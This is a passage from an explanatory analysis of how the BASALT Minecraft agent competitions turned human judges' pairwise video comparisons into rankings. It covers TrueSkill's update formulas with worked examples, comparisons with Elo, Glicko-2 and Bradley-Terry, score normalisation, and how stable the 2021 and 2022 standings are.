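The prices also come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, which has closed. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reports that Amazon stopped accepting new customers in July and gave no specific reason for the closure. Researchers can still use the judging software that Milani and colleagues released, because it runs as a separate web page that judges can reach from anywhere. But another platform's acceptance rate would not measure the same thing, and the new judges may have different tastes.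 In their proposal for the first competition, Shah and colleagues expected a second evaluation with other people to give similar results, though not necessarily identical numbers. A researcher could test this by having new judges compare the stored videos from 100 of the 2022 matches, for about 490 dollars at the old price.

### Time on the calendar

In 2021 the organisers finished the evaluation and announced the winners only about a week before the competition's workshop. They had received fewer submissions than expected, and none of the top teams had used live human feedback in training, which made it easier to retrain and check the agents. Even so, Shah and colleagues advised future organisers to leave three months between the submission deadline and the workshop.

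Watching videos accounts for little of that time. In 2022, 65 workers spent 273 hours judging, an average of about four hours each. The other steps have to happen one after another. The organisers retrained each finalist's agent for up to four days, with up to ten hours of human feedback, inspected the code, debugged the form and read the justifications. They also collected more answers on the pen and house tasks, where draws were common, to make the results more reliable.

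### What human evaluation costs elsewhere

Recent work on other kinds of agent suggests that BASALT's comparisons were cheap. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates what it cost earlier projects to have people label traces (step-by-step records of what an agent did). One project reported 84.3 hours for 184 traces, which is about 27.5 minutes per trace, or about 9.20 dollars at an assumed 20 dollars an hour. The estimate for another project is 38 dollars per trace.

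Pairwise comparison can also be slow. For *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three experienced engineers trained for two hours, then took an average of 68 minutes per case to compare pairs of evaluation plans and their code. Much of the gap with BASALT comes from the material, since an engineer has to read code, while a BASALT judge can see at a glance that a player has built nothing. The people who rated computer-generated driving videos for *WorldLens* (2025) took only about two minutes and eight seconds per rating, but there were so many ratings that the work took more than 930 hours.

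Repeated checking adds to the hours of work. For *OSReward* (2026), three annotators independently labelled each recording of an agent operating a computer and wrote down their reasons, and experienced researchers settled the disagreements. This took roughly 800 hours, about three times the judging time for BASALT, which needed only one worker's answer for each match. *AgentHorizon* (2026) reports 7.15 hours of work for each of 850 recordings of people using computers, including 4 hours to design and record the task and 1.7 hours for the first review. The supplier had estimated 1,960 hours for the whole job, but extra rounds of review brought it to 6,077.5.

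## How pairwise choices become ratings

In each of the 3,049 valid answers, a judge picked a winner or called a draw, and the organisers had to rank 17 agents from these answers. Counting wins would not be enough, because agents did not meet the same opponents equally often. An agent that wins half its matches against human experts has done far better than one that wins half against the random agent. A rating system corrects for this by taking the strength of each opponent into account. The BASALT organisers used TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers developed to match players of similar ability in online Xbox games.

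### Skill, performance and the draw margin

Nobody can observe an agent's skill directly, so TrueSkill represents it as a normal distribution (a bell curve) over its possible values. The mean, μ, is the best estimate of the skill, and the standard deviation, σ, measures the uncertainty. If the model is right, the true skill lies within about two σ of μ with 95% probability.

An agent does not do equally well every time, so the model distinguishes skill from performance. *TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel) defines a player's performance in one match as the player's skill plus random noise with standard deviation β, which is the same for all players. In BASALT, this noise has to cover both the agent's luck in the recording and the judge's view of it.

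The player with the higher performance wins, unless the two performances differ by less than a draw margin, ε. In that case the match is a draw. The margin follows from the share of matches that end in draws:

draw probability = 2Φ(ε / (√2 β)) − 1

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below x. A wider margin produces more draws.

The usual starting values are μ = 25, σ = 25/3 and β = 25/6. With 10% draws, ε is 0.740. Adding 100 to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, because only the gaps between ratings matter. A player whose skill is β higher than the opponent's performs better about 76% of the time.

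### The update formulas

Before a match between players 1 and 2, the expected difference in their performances is μ₁ − μ₂. The standard deviation of that difference is c, where

c² = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²

The quantity c combines the noise in both performances with the uncertainty about both skills. Two ratios shorten the formulas. The expected gap in units of c is t = (μ₁ − μ₂)/c, and the draw margin in the same units is e = ε/c. The function φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x.

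If player 1 wins, the difference in performances must have been greater than ε. The system cuts off the part of the bell curve below ε and works out the mean and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of what is left. That gives two correction factors:

v = φ(t − e) / Φ(t − e)

w = v × (v + t − e)

If the players draw, the difference must have been between −ε and ε, so the system keeps only the middle of the curve:

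v = [φ(e + t) − φ(e − t)] / [Φ(e − t) − Φ(−e − t)]

w = v² + [(e − t) φ(e − t) + (e + t) φ(e + t)] / [Φ(e − t) − Φ(−e − t)]

The same four update rules then apply to wins and draws:

- new μ₁ = μ₁ + (σ₁²/c) × v
- new μ₂ = μ₂ − (σ₂²/c) × v
- new σ₁² = σ₁² × (1 − (σ₁²/c²) × w)
- new σ₂² = σ₂² × (1 − (σ₂²/c²) × w)

The factor v is large when the result is surprising and sets how far the means move. The factor w lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much uncertainty the match removes. Each player's change also scales with that player's σ², so a result moves a newcomer's mean much further than that of an agent with a long record. After a draw, v is negative if player 1 was the favourite, so the favourite loses points.

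### A win, a draw and an upset

Two new agents both have μ = 25 and σ = 8.333, so c² = 34.722 + 69.444 + 69.444 = 173.611. This gives c = 13.176 and e = 0.740/13.176 = 0.0562. For both agents, σ²/c is 5.2705 and σ²/c² is 0.4.

Suppose agent 1 wins. The expected gap is zero, so t − e = −0.0562. At that point, the bell curve's height is 0.3983 and the probability below the point is 0.4776, which gives v = 0.8340 and w = 0.6487. The winner gains 5.2705 × 0.8340 = 4.396 points and the loser loses the same amount. Each variance becomes 69.444 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.6487) = 51.425, so each σ falls to 7.171.

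If they draw instead, v is zero, so neither mean changes. But w is 0.9989, so each variance falls to 41.70 and each σ to 6.457.

In the upset, agent 2 starts at 30 and agent 1, still at 25, wins. Here t = −5/13.176 = −0.3795, and v rises to 1.0944. Agent 1 gains 5.768 points and moves above agent 2. If agent 2 had won, the ratings would have moved by only 3.18 points.

The Python package that implements TrueSkill provides a check. Its documentation, *TrueSkill* (Lee, 2018), gives the figures for the win and the draw, and its download page, PyPI's *A rating system for video games*, gives those for the upset.

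| Match | Calculated above | Reference implementation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 beats 25 | 29.396 and 20.604, σ 7.171 | 29.396 and 20.604, σ 7.171 |
| 25 draws with 25 | 25.000 and 25.000, σ 6.457 | 25.000 and 25.000, σ 6.458 |
| 25 beats 30 | 30.768 and 24.232, σ 7.030 | 30.768 and 24.232, σ 7.030 |

The last digit for the draw differs because the calculation left out one of the package's default settings. Before every match, the package adds (25/300)² to each player's variance because people's skills change over time. With this drift included, the formulas also give 6.458.

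The same upset changes the ratings much less after many matches. If both agents had σ = 1.5 when the agent rated 25 beat the one rated 30, each rating would move by only 0.52 points.

### What a draw does to a rating

In the example, a draw reduced uncertainty more than a win did. A draw with a narrow margin means the two performances were almost equal, while a win means only that one was higher by an unknown amount. If one side is rated 30 and the other 25, a draw moves the ratings to about 28 and 27 and lowers both σ values to about 6.46.

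TrueSkill counts a draw as strong evidence that two agents are close in skill, which is awkward for BASALT. Milani and colleagues call the draws uninformative, and they are right that a draw does little to separate two agents. TrueSkill's inference is reasonable if the judge calls a draw because neither agent built anything. But if the judge does so because the videos were long and the difference was hard to see, TrueSkill moves their ratings closer together for no good reason and becomes more confident in them.

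The draw margin also has to fit the data. The 2022 draw rates of 28% to 44% were well above the package's default of 10%. With a 40% setting, the draw margin ε is 3.09, and a win between two new agents moves each rating by 5.02 points, compared with 4.40 under the default. Milani and colleagues refer readers to their evaluation server's code for the TrueSkill procedure and do not list the settings. The choice probably affects the order of the agents less than the distances between their ratings.

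### Choosing the next pair

The organisers also used the TrueSkill ratings to choose which pairs to judge, picking those that would reduce uncertainty most. Milani and colleagues give no formula for choosing these pairs, but the update rules show which matches reduce uncertainty most.

A match is most informative when its result is hard to predict. *Ranking and Matchmaking* (Graepel and Herbrich, 2006) explains this in terms of information. A match with two possible results yields at most one bit, and much less if the ratings already make the winner obvious. When one player wins 99% of the time, a match yields about 0.08 bits on average. Having judges repeatedly compare an expert human with the random agent would therefore waste most of the judging budget.

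A match also reduces uncertainty more when σ is large. When one new agent beats another, their combined variance falls by about 36. A win between two equal agents with σ = 1.5 lowers theirs by about 0.17, roughly 200 times less.

These two considerations can conflict with the measure that TrueSkill uses to find fair games. Herbrich and colleagues define match quality as

√(2β²/c²) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2c²))

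TrueSkill's match quality is the chance of a draw, relative to the highest possible chance, when the draw margin is tiny. "TrueSkill: A Bayesian Skill Rating System" argues that good matches are also the informative ones, because both are hard to predict. That holds when comparing opponents with similar σ, the uncertainty in an agent's rating. But match quality is only 45% for two new agents and 94% for two equal agents with σ = 1.5, so an organiser who maximised it would keep pairing agents whose ratings were already settled. The organiser has to account for σ separately or calculate the expected fall in variance directly.

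Any rule of this kind gives agents unequal opponents. Most matches are between agents of similar strength, so raw win rates drift towards 50% and stop being comparable. Agents at the top and bottom of the table rarely meet directly, so the rating gap between them depends on chains of closer matches and on the shape of the bell curve. In BASALT, the 394 comparisons among six selected agents, which included both experts and the random agent, average 26 per pair, against 22 for all pairs. That average doesn't show how often the experts met the random agent, but the released data would.

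A more cautious rule can limit the imbalance. In *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) had professional designers and developers compare websites built by ten AI tools. Their software scored each possible pair on uncertainty, match quality, how often each tool had appeared and whether the opponents were new to each other. It penalised pairs that the same expert had already seen. Unequal opponents may still have affected the results. The tool Base44 won 47.4% of its matches and Same.new won 45.8%, yet Same.new is rated slightly higher, at 23.57 against 23.47. Tougher opponents could explain this, but the researchers also averaged ratings over 30 prompts, which alone can change the order.

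### Elo, Glicko-2 and Bradley-Terry

TrueSkill is one of several ways of turning comparisons into ratings. The oldest in wide use is Elo, which Arpad Elo introduced for chess in 1959. Each player has a single number, R. In the common version, player 1's expected score against player 2 is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

After the match, player 1's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Player 2's rating changes by the opposite amount. K sets the step size. With K = 24, a player who beats an equal gains 12 points, and a 1400 who beats a 1500 gains 15.4. Elo does not track the uncertainty in a rating, so K stays the same whether a player has played two matches or two hundred, unless the organiser changes it.

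Glicko-2, by the statistician Mark Glickman, adds two numbers to the rating r. The deviation, d, plays the role of σ in TrueSkill. The volatility, u, measures how erratic the player's results are, and makes the deviation grow again between periods of play. The system collects matches into rating periods and updates each player once per period, in four steps:

1. For each opponent j, calculate g = 1/√(1 + 3dⱼ²/π²), which is close to 1 for a well-known opponent and smaller for an uncertain one.
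2. Calculate the expected score E = 1/(1 + e^(−g(r − rⱼ))).
3. Update u from the size of the surprises, then find the new deviation d′ from 1/d′² = 1/(d² + u²) + Σ g²E(1 − E).
4. Set the new rating to r + d′² × Σ g(S − E).

The sums run over all matches in the period, and one unit of r or d equals about 174 of the points that players see.

The Bradley-Terry model is different in kind, because it does not update anything match by match. It assigns each agent a strength θ and assumes that agent i beats agent j with probability

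P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

The researcher finds the strengths that make the full set of answers most probable. At the solution, each agent's expected number of wins equals the number it won. If there are only two agents and one wins eight of their ten comparisons, their strengths differ by ln(8/2) = 1.39. Standard errors come from the same fit or from repeating it on random resamples of the answers. The basic model has no draws, so a researcher either counts a draw as half a win for each agent or extends the formula. The fit also gives an infinite strength to any agent that never loses, such as an expert human who wins every comparison against weak competitors. Researchers usually prevent this with a mild starting assumption that all strengths are near the average, similar to TrueSkill's starting curve.

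Herbrich and colleagues point out that these systems are closely related. The logistic version of Elo assumes the same win probabilities as Bradley-Terry, and the version that uses bell curves corresponds to an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which TrueSkill also builds on. The 2022 team KAIROS used the Bradley-Terry formula for a different purpose, to train a reward function from people's choices between videos.

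| Method | What it holds for each agent | Treatment of draws | Does the order of answers matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | One number | Half a win each | Yes |
| Glicko-2 | Rating, deviation and volatility | Half a win each | Between rating periods, but not within one |
| TrueSkill | Mean and uncertainty | A margin set from the draw rate | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry | One strength, with standard errors from the fit | None in the basic model | No |

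### Were the reasons for TrueSkill good ones?

Milani and colleagues explain their choice of TrueSkill by comparing it with Elo and with grading each agent by itself. They say it improves on Elo by handling comparisons of more than two agents and by estimating uncertainty.

BASALT never used the multi-player support, since every judge saw two videos. The organisers suggest that showing more than two might save money. This is plausible because a strict ranking of three videos has six possible outcomes and carries up to 2.6 bits, or 0.86 per video watched, while a choice between two carries at most 0.5 per video. But the judge would have to remember three house builds at once, and nobody tested whether the answers would be as good. Elo could also handle more than two videos, since Graepel and Herbrich describe a simple extension that treats a match among several players as a set of two-player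 duels and averages the updates.

TrueSkill's uncertainty estimate, σ, is an advantage over plain Elo. With a large fixed step, Elo ratings jump after every result, and with a small one Graepel and Herbrich found that they took more than 100 games to settle. A BASALT agent had about 90 comparisons per task, so an Elo rating with a small step might still have been changing when the judging ended. TrueSkill takes large steps early and small ones later without manual tuning, and the organisers also used σ to choose which pair to compare next.

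The evidence that TrueSkill predicts results better than Elo is weaker for one-against-one matches. Herbrich and colleagues tested both systems on results from the trial version of the shooting game Halo 2. In one-against-one matches, Elo picked the wrong winner 33.24% of the time and TrueSkill 32.44%. The gap was much larger when each system predicted the matches the other rated closest, where Elo was wrong 40.57% of the time and TrueSkill 30.83%. In games between small teams, Elo predicted slightly better over the full set.

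The comparison also leaves out other methods that estimate uncertainty. Glicko-2 keeps an uncertainty for each player, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives standard errors. TrueSkill's advantages over those two would have to be its treatment of draws and its convenience during judging, since ready-made software could update the ratings after each answer.

Like the margins of error on win rates, σ treats every answer as independent, whichever system produces it. A small σ therefore shows only that the rating is based on many answers, which may all share one mistake. The organisers also left σ out of the final score, combining only the means from the four tasks. Xbox Live, by contrast, showed players μ − 3σ so that nobody could top a leaderboard through a few lucky games.

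### Why the order of the answers matters

TrueSkill processes one match at a time and keeps only each player's μ and σ. It does not re-evaluate earlier matches using later results, so the same answers can produce different ratings if they arrive in a different order.

Three answers are enough to show the effect. Judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. All three agents start at 25, with 10% draws and no drift:

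| After this answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 29.40 | 20.60 | 25.00 |
| B beats C | 29.40 | 25.05 | 19.00 |
| C beats A | 22.73 | 25.05 | 25.12 |

A finishes last, but if the same answers arrive in the order B beats C, C beats A, A beats B, B finishes last on 22.73 and A comes top. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three agents the same strength in either case, because it depends only on how often each agent beat each of the others, and here every agent won once and lost once.

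The problem arises in the second row of the table. After B beats C, B looks stronger, so A's earlier win over B deserves more credit, but A's rating stays at 29.40. An exact calculation would keep track of the link between A's and B's skills, and with fixed skills it would give the same result whatever the order of the comparisons. TrueSkill discards the link to keep the calculation fast. Drift adds to the effect by making recent answers count slightly more than old ones.

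These features suit the system's original purpose. According to Herbrich and colleagues, the Xbox service processed hundreds of thousands of games a day and needed a new estimate after each one. Its players also improved with practice, so their recent results were a better guide to their skill. BASALT agents never change, and a judge in January watches the same recording that another judge watched in November, so there is no reason to give the January answer more weight.

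With about 90 comparisons per agent on each task, the order of the answers probably matters far less than in a three-match example. It could still change the ranking of agents with close ratings, and Milani and colleagues report no rerun with the answers shuffled. For a fixed set of agents, it would be better to use TrueSkill to choose pairs during the judging, then fit all the answers jointly for the final ranking. Choosing pairs adaptively does not rule out a joint fit, because each choice depended only on earlier answers, which are also in the data. Herbrich and colleagues planned a similar joint analysis of historical chess games.

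Putting all the answers into a single Glicko-2 rating period would also remove the effect of order, but every opponent would still have its starting rating, so a win over an expert would count no more than a win over the random agent.

### When no single order exists

All four methods describe an agent's ability on a task with a single number, so they cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. The data may contain such cycles. If A has β more skill than B, and B has β more than C, the model gives A a 76% chance of beating B, B the same chance of beating C, and A a 92% chance of beating C.

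A single cycle of three answers is no cause for concern. If three agents are equally good and each pair meets once, with no draws, a cycle occurs by chance a quarter of the time. A cycle that persists over many answers is a problem, and it can occur even when every judge is consistent. Suppose three agents build houses. A's is sturdy but in the wrong style, B's matches the style but has no roof, and C's is complete and well matched but blocks the path. One judge ranks them A, B, C. Another cares most about style and ranks them B, C, A, and a third wants a finished house and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Different seeds could have the same effect if each agent does best in a different landscape.

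A Bradley-Terry fit to many such answers, with each pair compared equally often, gives the three agents equal strengths and predicts an even chance in every match, although one agent in each pair actually wins two times in three. TrueSkill also gives them nearly equal ratings, with small differences that depend on the most recent answers. Its σ keeps falling because the update formulas reduce it after every match, whether or not the results fit the model, so a small σ does not show that the model's assumptions are correct.

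The choice of pairs can also create an order where there is none. Suppose judges compare A with B 30 times and each of the other pairs 9 times, and the two-in-three rates hold exactly. A wins 23 of its 39 matches, C wins 9 of 18 and B wins 16 of 39. Bradley-Terry then ranks them A, C, B, although most judges prefer C to A and B to C. A comes top only because it was compared more often with B, which it usually beats, than with C. An adaptive rule can easily produce schedules this uneven.

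A researcher can look for cycles by comparing each pair's actual results with those the ratings predict. BASALT has too few answers per pair for this. Distinguishing a win rate of two in three from an even chance takes about 35 decisive answers per pair, and the judges gave only five or six per pair on each task, many of them draws. Pooling the four tasks would raise the number to 22, but would also mix agents' different strengths. If a cycle did exist, the questionnaire answers on location, style and harm would help explain it, since they record separately the qualities that the rating merges.

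### Rating from few votes

Jung and colleagues also show how sparse votes affect ratings. They collected 4,075 votes, more than BASALT, but gave each tool a separate rating on each of the 30 prompts, starting from a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.33. This produced 300 ratings, each based on about 27 votes, with roughly three votes per pair of tools on each prompt. A tool's overall score is the average of its 30 means.

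They switched off drift, which is right for finished websites that cannot improve between votes. They also switched off draws, because experts had to choose which of two projects they would be more likely to deliver to a client. But forcing a choice between two equally bad attempts adds random votes, so ruling out draws might not have suited BASALT's pen and house tasks.

The top tool, Orchids, scored 30.12 (95% interval 26.61 to 33.55), and the next, Figma Make, scored 27.46 (24.11 to 30.81). Jung and colleagues describe Orchids as substantially ahead, although its interval overlaps those of all the other tools except the bottom two.

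The intervals are probably too wide for the headline score. The reported σ is about 1.7 for every tool, and 27 even matches with no draws would reduce the σ of a single rating from 8.33 to about 1.6. The reported σ therefore looks like the uncertainty of a rating on one prompt, but the headline score averages 30 such ratings. If the errors on different prompts were independent, the average would have a σ of about 0.3, and a lead of 2.66 points would be clear. The raw results support this reading, since Orchids won 67.5% of about 815 matches and Figma Make 57.1%, a gap well beyond the margin of error. The errors are not fully independent, because the same experts voted on many prompts, so the true σ of the average is somewhere between 0.3 and 1.7.

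Fitting one Bradley-Terry model to all 4,075 votes instead might have supported a firmer ranking, although it would assume that a tool is equally strong on every prompt. Each pair of tools was compared about 90 times over the whole study, four times as often as a pair of BASALT agents. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots, also fits its votes jointly. Jung and colleagues report that its ranking of more than 50 models rests on over 240,000 votes.

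## How task ratings become one ranking, and how stable it is

Each BASALT agent received four TrueSkill ratings, one per task, but the organisers needed a single number to award the prizes. The gaps between agents were much wider on some tasks than on others, so the result of a simple average would have depended mostly on the task with the widest gaps.

### The rule and its floor

The organisers took the mean of each agent's rating, x, and compared it with the ratings of all the agents on the same task. If m is the average of those ratings and s their standard deviation, then

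normalised score = (x − m) / max(s, 1)

An agent's final score is the average of its four normalised scores. The appendix to the 2022 account describes a sum, which gives the same order, but the published table shows averages. The quantity s measures how far apart the agents are, and is different from σ, the uncertainty in one agent's rating.

Without the floor of 1, the rule would magnify meaningless differences. Suppose four agents all fail to build a house and are rated 25.1, 25.0, 25.0 and 24.9. Then s is 0.08, and dividing by it gives the first agent a score of 1.22. If the same agents are rated 30, 25, 25 and 20 on the cave task, s is 4.08 and the first agent again scores 1.22, so a lead of 0.1 points would count as much as a lead of 5 points. With the floor, the first agent scores 0.1 on the house task and still scores 1.22 on the cave task.

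Shah and colleagues report that σ was typically about 0.7 in 2021, so a lead of 0.1 could easily have been noise. The floor is only a little higher than that, so it removes the worst exaggeration but still lets some noise through.

### The 2021 standings

The table shows six of the eleven agents on the 2021 leaderboard. The last column is a recalculation that averages each agent's place, from 1 to 11, across the four tasks. Tied agents share a place.

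| Team | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 | 5.13 |
| obsidian | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 1.75 |
| NotYourRL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 2.75 |
| mina | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 4.75 |
| yamato.kataoka | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.24 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 5.63 |
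| Baseline | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 | 7.75 |

KAIROS won the competition because of its score on one task. It was below average on two of the others and only slightly above average on the third. Normalising did not prevent this, although the organisers wrote that it keeps any one task from unduly driving the final scores. With eleven agents, the highest possible normalised score on one task is 10/√11, or about 3.02, and KAIROS came close to that on the waterfall task.

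The organisers' choice of floor also decided who won. Where the floor had no effect, a task's scores have a standard deviation of 1. This is true of the waterfall task, but the standard deviations for the pen, cave and house tasks are about 0.75, 0.55 and 0.09. Without the floor, obsidian would have won with about 1.28, followed by NotYourRL on 0.85, mina on 0.65 and KAIROS on 0.48. Much of this change would have come from the house task, where mina's score would have risen from 0.18 to almost 2. The organisers were right to prevent that, because no agent had made much progress on the task.

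Average rank puts obsidian first, NotYourRL second, mina third and KAIROS fourth. This rule ignores the size of a lead, so KAIROS gets no more credit for its waterfalls than it would for narrowly beating obsidian. *Deviation Ratings* (2025), which proposes a different rating method, gives this as the main drawback of methods that use only the order of results. Average rank also turns noise into differences in rank. KAIROS came joint ninth on the house task, 0.24 points behind the leader, and that hurt its average rank as much as a real failure would have. Without the house task, KAIROS moves up to third.

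The normalised average suits a competition that wants to reward a large advance, even on a single task. Average rank is better for choosing a method to use on several tasks, where a user needs reliable results more than one spectacular success. The second purpose seems closer to one of the organisers' aims, since they hoped that scoring all four tasks would encourage general methods over hand-written solutions to each. Obsidian trained its agents by the same imitation-learning method on every task, changing only a few settings, while KAIROS combined a learned navigation system with hand-designed subtasks. But average rank should treat agents as tied when their ratings are too close to separate, or a task like the house will add little except noise.

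### The 2022 standings

In 2022 the organisers added two expert humans and a random agent to the pool. The table shows the top four teams and the four reference agents.

| Agent | Average score | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
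| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| JustATry | −0.15 | −0.31 | −0.02 | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| Baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

GoUp led on every task except the cave, where UniTeam did better. GoUp's advantage came mostly from the waterfall and the house, which fits its method of finding a suitable place with trained image recognition and then building with scripts. Ranking the eleven listed teams by average rank leaves the first six in the same order, so, unlike in 2021, the prizes did not depend on the choice of ranking rule.

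The text of the retrospective by Milani and colleagues gives GoUp's overall score as 2.09, which matches neither the average in the table, 0.73, nor the sum of its four scores, 2.91. Milani and colleagues may have calculated it from the teams alone, since normalising the eleven listed teams against one another, with no floor, gives GoUp about 2.15. Either way, the same answers can give an agent a score of 0.73 or of more than 2, depending on whether the pool includes the experts and the random agent.

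### Would a second evaluation give the same order?

Shah and colleagues thought that rerunning the 2021 evaluation could plausibly reorder the top three, and a rough calculation supports them. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, an uncertainty of 0.7 on each task gives an uncertainty of about 0.35 in a team's average (0.7/√4) and about 0.5 in the difference between two teams' averages. KAIROS led obsidian by 0.06 and NotYourRL by 0.12. On these figures, there is about a 45% chance that obsidian was really better than KAIROS.

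KAIROS led obsidian by a total of 0.24 points over all four tasks. If the judge had preferred obsidian in a late house match that the judge instead called a draw, that answer would have shifted the ratings by 0.14 to 0.29 points in obsidian's favor, depending on the draw margin and assuming TrueSkill's usual settings and a σ of 0.7. One or two such answers, out of thousands, would therefore have changed the winner.

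The organisers were more confident about the gap between the top three and everyone else. But NotYourRL led mina by 0.50, which is only about one standard error by the same calculation. The true noise may be smaller than σ. On the house task, errors of 0.7 should have spread the ratings far more widely than 0.09, even if all the agents were equally bad. Most of those matches were probably draws, which keep ratings close together. However, σ doesn't account for judges seeing the same few recordings repeatedly, which could make the true noise larger.

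The 2021 public leaderboard used much less data, and its order was completely different from the final one. Draws made up 80% of answers that year. If that rate held on the public site, an agent with 20 comparisons would have had about four decisive answers across four tasks. The thin data may not fully explain the difference in order, because the voters were not the contractors and some were competitors.

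For 2022, Milani and colleagues plot each rating with a bar of one standard deviation but do not test which gaps are real. GoUp's lead of 0.60 is ten times KAIROS's lead of the year before. The floor does not seem to have applied in 2022, so one unit of score equals at least one TrueSkill point, and GoUp's lead is at least 0.60 in raw ratings. Second and third place are much closer, at 0.13 and 0.06. The teams from fourth to eleventh lie within 0.23 of each other, and another round of judging could easily change their order.

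### Why the two years cannot be compared directly

GoUp's 0.73 in 2022 and KAIROS's 0.67 in 2021 are not on a common scale, because each measures distance from the average of a different group. Each year's average is set to zero, so if every agent had improved by the same amount, the scores would not change. Milani and colleagues remark that the better scores were about the same as the previous year's, but that does not show that the agents were no better.

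The scores depend on the group's spread as well as its average. In 2022 the two experts accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of the squared differences on each task, which raised s and brought the teams' scores closer together. In 2021 the pool included no humans, and the teams' scores spread across the whole scale.

Counting the teams that beat the baseline does not avoid the problem, because the baseline changed between the two years. Seven of the ten teams beat it on the 2021 leaderboard, and eight of the eleven listed teams did in 2022. (The retrospective's summary of participation gives ten and eleven, which does not agree with its own leaderboard.) The 2022 baseline was built on OpenAI's VPT model, which could already move around Minecraft, and the 2021 baseline was not, so beating the baseline was probably a greater achievement in 2022.

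Reference agents can link evaluations if the same agents, or their recordings, appear in each one. A researcher would then fix two points on the scale, for example 0 for the random agent and 100 for the average of the two experts. An agent's position is

100 × (agent − random) / (experts − random)

Both steps of the normalisation cancel out, so the result no longer depends on the average and spread of the other entrants. On this scale GoUp scores 57, UniTeam 41 and the 2022 baseline 28. By task, GoUp scores 52 for the cave, 72 for the waterfall, 39 for the pen and 65 for the house. These are positions on a rating scale, so 57 does not mean that GoUp's work was 57% as good as an expert's.

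Chatbot Arena fixes the score of one model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 and expresses the others relative to it. One fixed point is enough because the site never divides scores by the spread of the pool, so a gap of a given size always means the same chance of winning. Under BASALT's normalisation, a gap no longer has that fixed meaning, so BASALT needs two fixed points.

Neither method can now link 2021 with 2022, because no agent took part in both evaluations. The released seeds and recordings make a link possible for later work. But if new judges prefer GoUp to the baseline much more or less often than the 2022 judges did, the change in judges has shifted the scale, and the fixed points will not correct for it.

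### How many votes hold up first place

Researchers have recently tested how fragile preference rankings are, mostly on leaderboards for language models. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the leader. Their method fits a Bradley-Terry model, estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two competitors, and removes the votes that contribute most. It then refits the model to check whether the order changes. Refitting confirms any reversal the method finds, but the method may miss a smaller set of votes that would also reverse the order.

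| Data | Comparisons | Removed votes that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| Professional men's tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench (80 prepared questions, expert judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

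The two votes in Chatbot Arena were upsets, in which a leading version of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker model. Another version of GPT-4 was almost level with it, so removing the two votes changed the order. When the researchers took the second-placed model out of the data, they had to remove 38 votes to displace the leader, and when they took out the second- to fifth-placed models, they had to remove 63. The stability of the top rank therefore depends more on the size of the lead than on the number of votes.

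These are worst cases, since the method picks the most damaging votes. Huang and colleagues also removed 1% of the votes at random, 100 times for each dataset. The leader never changed except on Chatbot Arena, where it stayed the same in 77 of the 100 trials. Losing votes at random is therefore much less dangerous to the ranking than having a few influential votes that happen to be wrong.

MT-bench is the closest to BASALT in size, and it was one of the most robust. Applying its 2.74% to BASALT's 3,049 answers would give 84 votes. That is too optimistic for most of the table, because MT-bench compared only six models and had about 224 votes per pair, while BASALT had about 22 per pair, divided among four tasks. The 2021 result, with its tiny margin at the top, is more like Chatbot Arena's. GoUp's first place in 2022 should be much harder to overturn, though nobody has published the same test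 on the BASALT data.

Such a test would be easy to run, and it is relevant here because the organisers discarded 417 answers, far more than the 92 that changed the leader on MT-bench. They did not choose these answers for their effect on the ranking, so the worst case is unlikely, but the answers were not a random sample either. Milani and colleagues released a list of the excluded workers, so a researcher could fit the ranking with and without their answers. A researcher could also leave out the busiest worker, who supplied about 300 answers. Removing each worker in turn would show whether any one person's answers decided a place in the ranking.

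Huang and colleagues also report a simple remedy used by Chatbot Arena, which refits the ratings on many random resamples of the votes to get an interval for each model. It places a model below another only if their intervals do not overlap, so models too close to separate share a place. Even so, removing 29 votes changed the set of models in first place. With BASALT's 2021 data, this rule would probably have put KAIROS, obsidian and NotYourRL joint first, which describes the evidence fairly but is awkward when the prizes differ.

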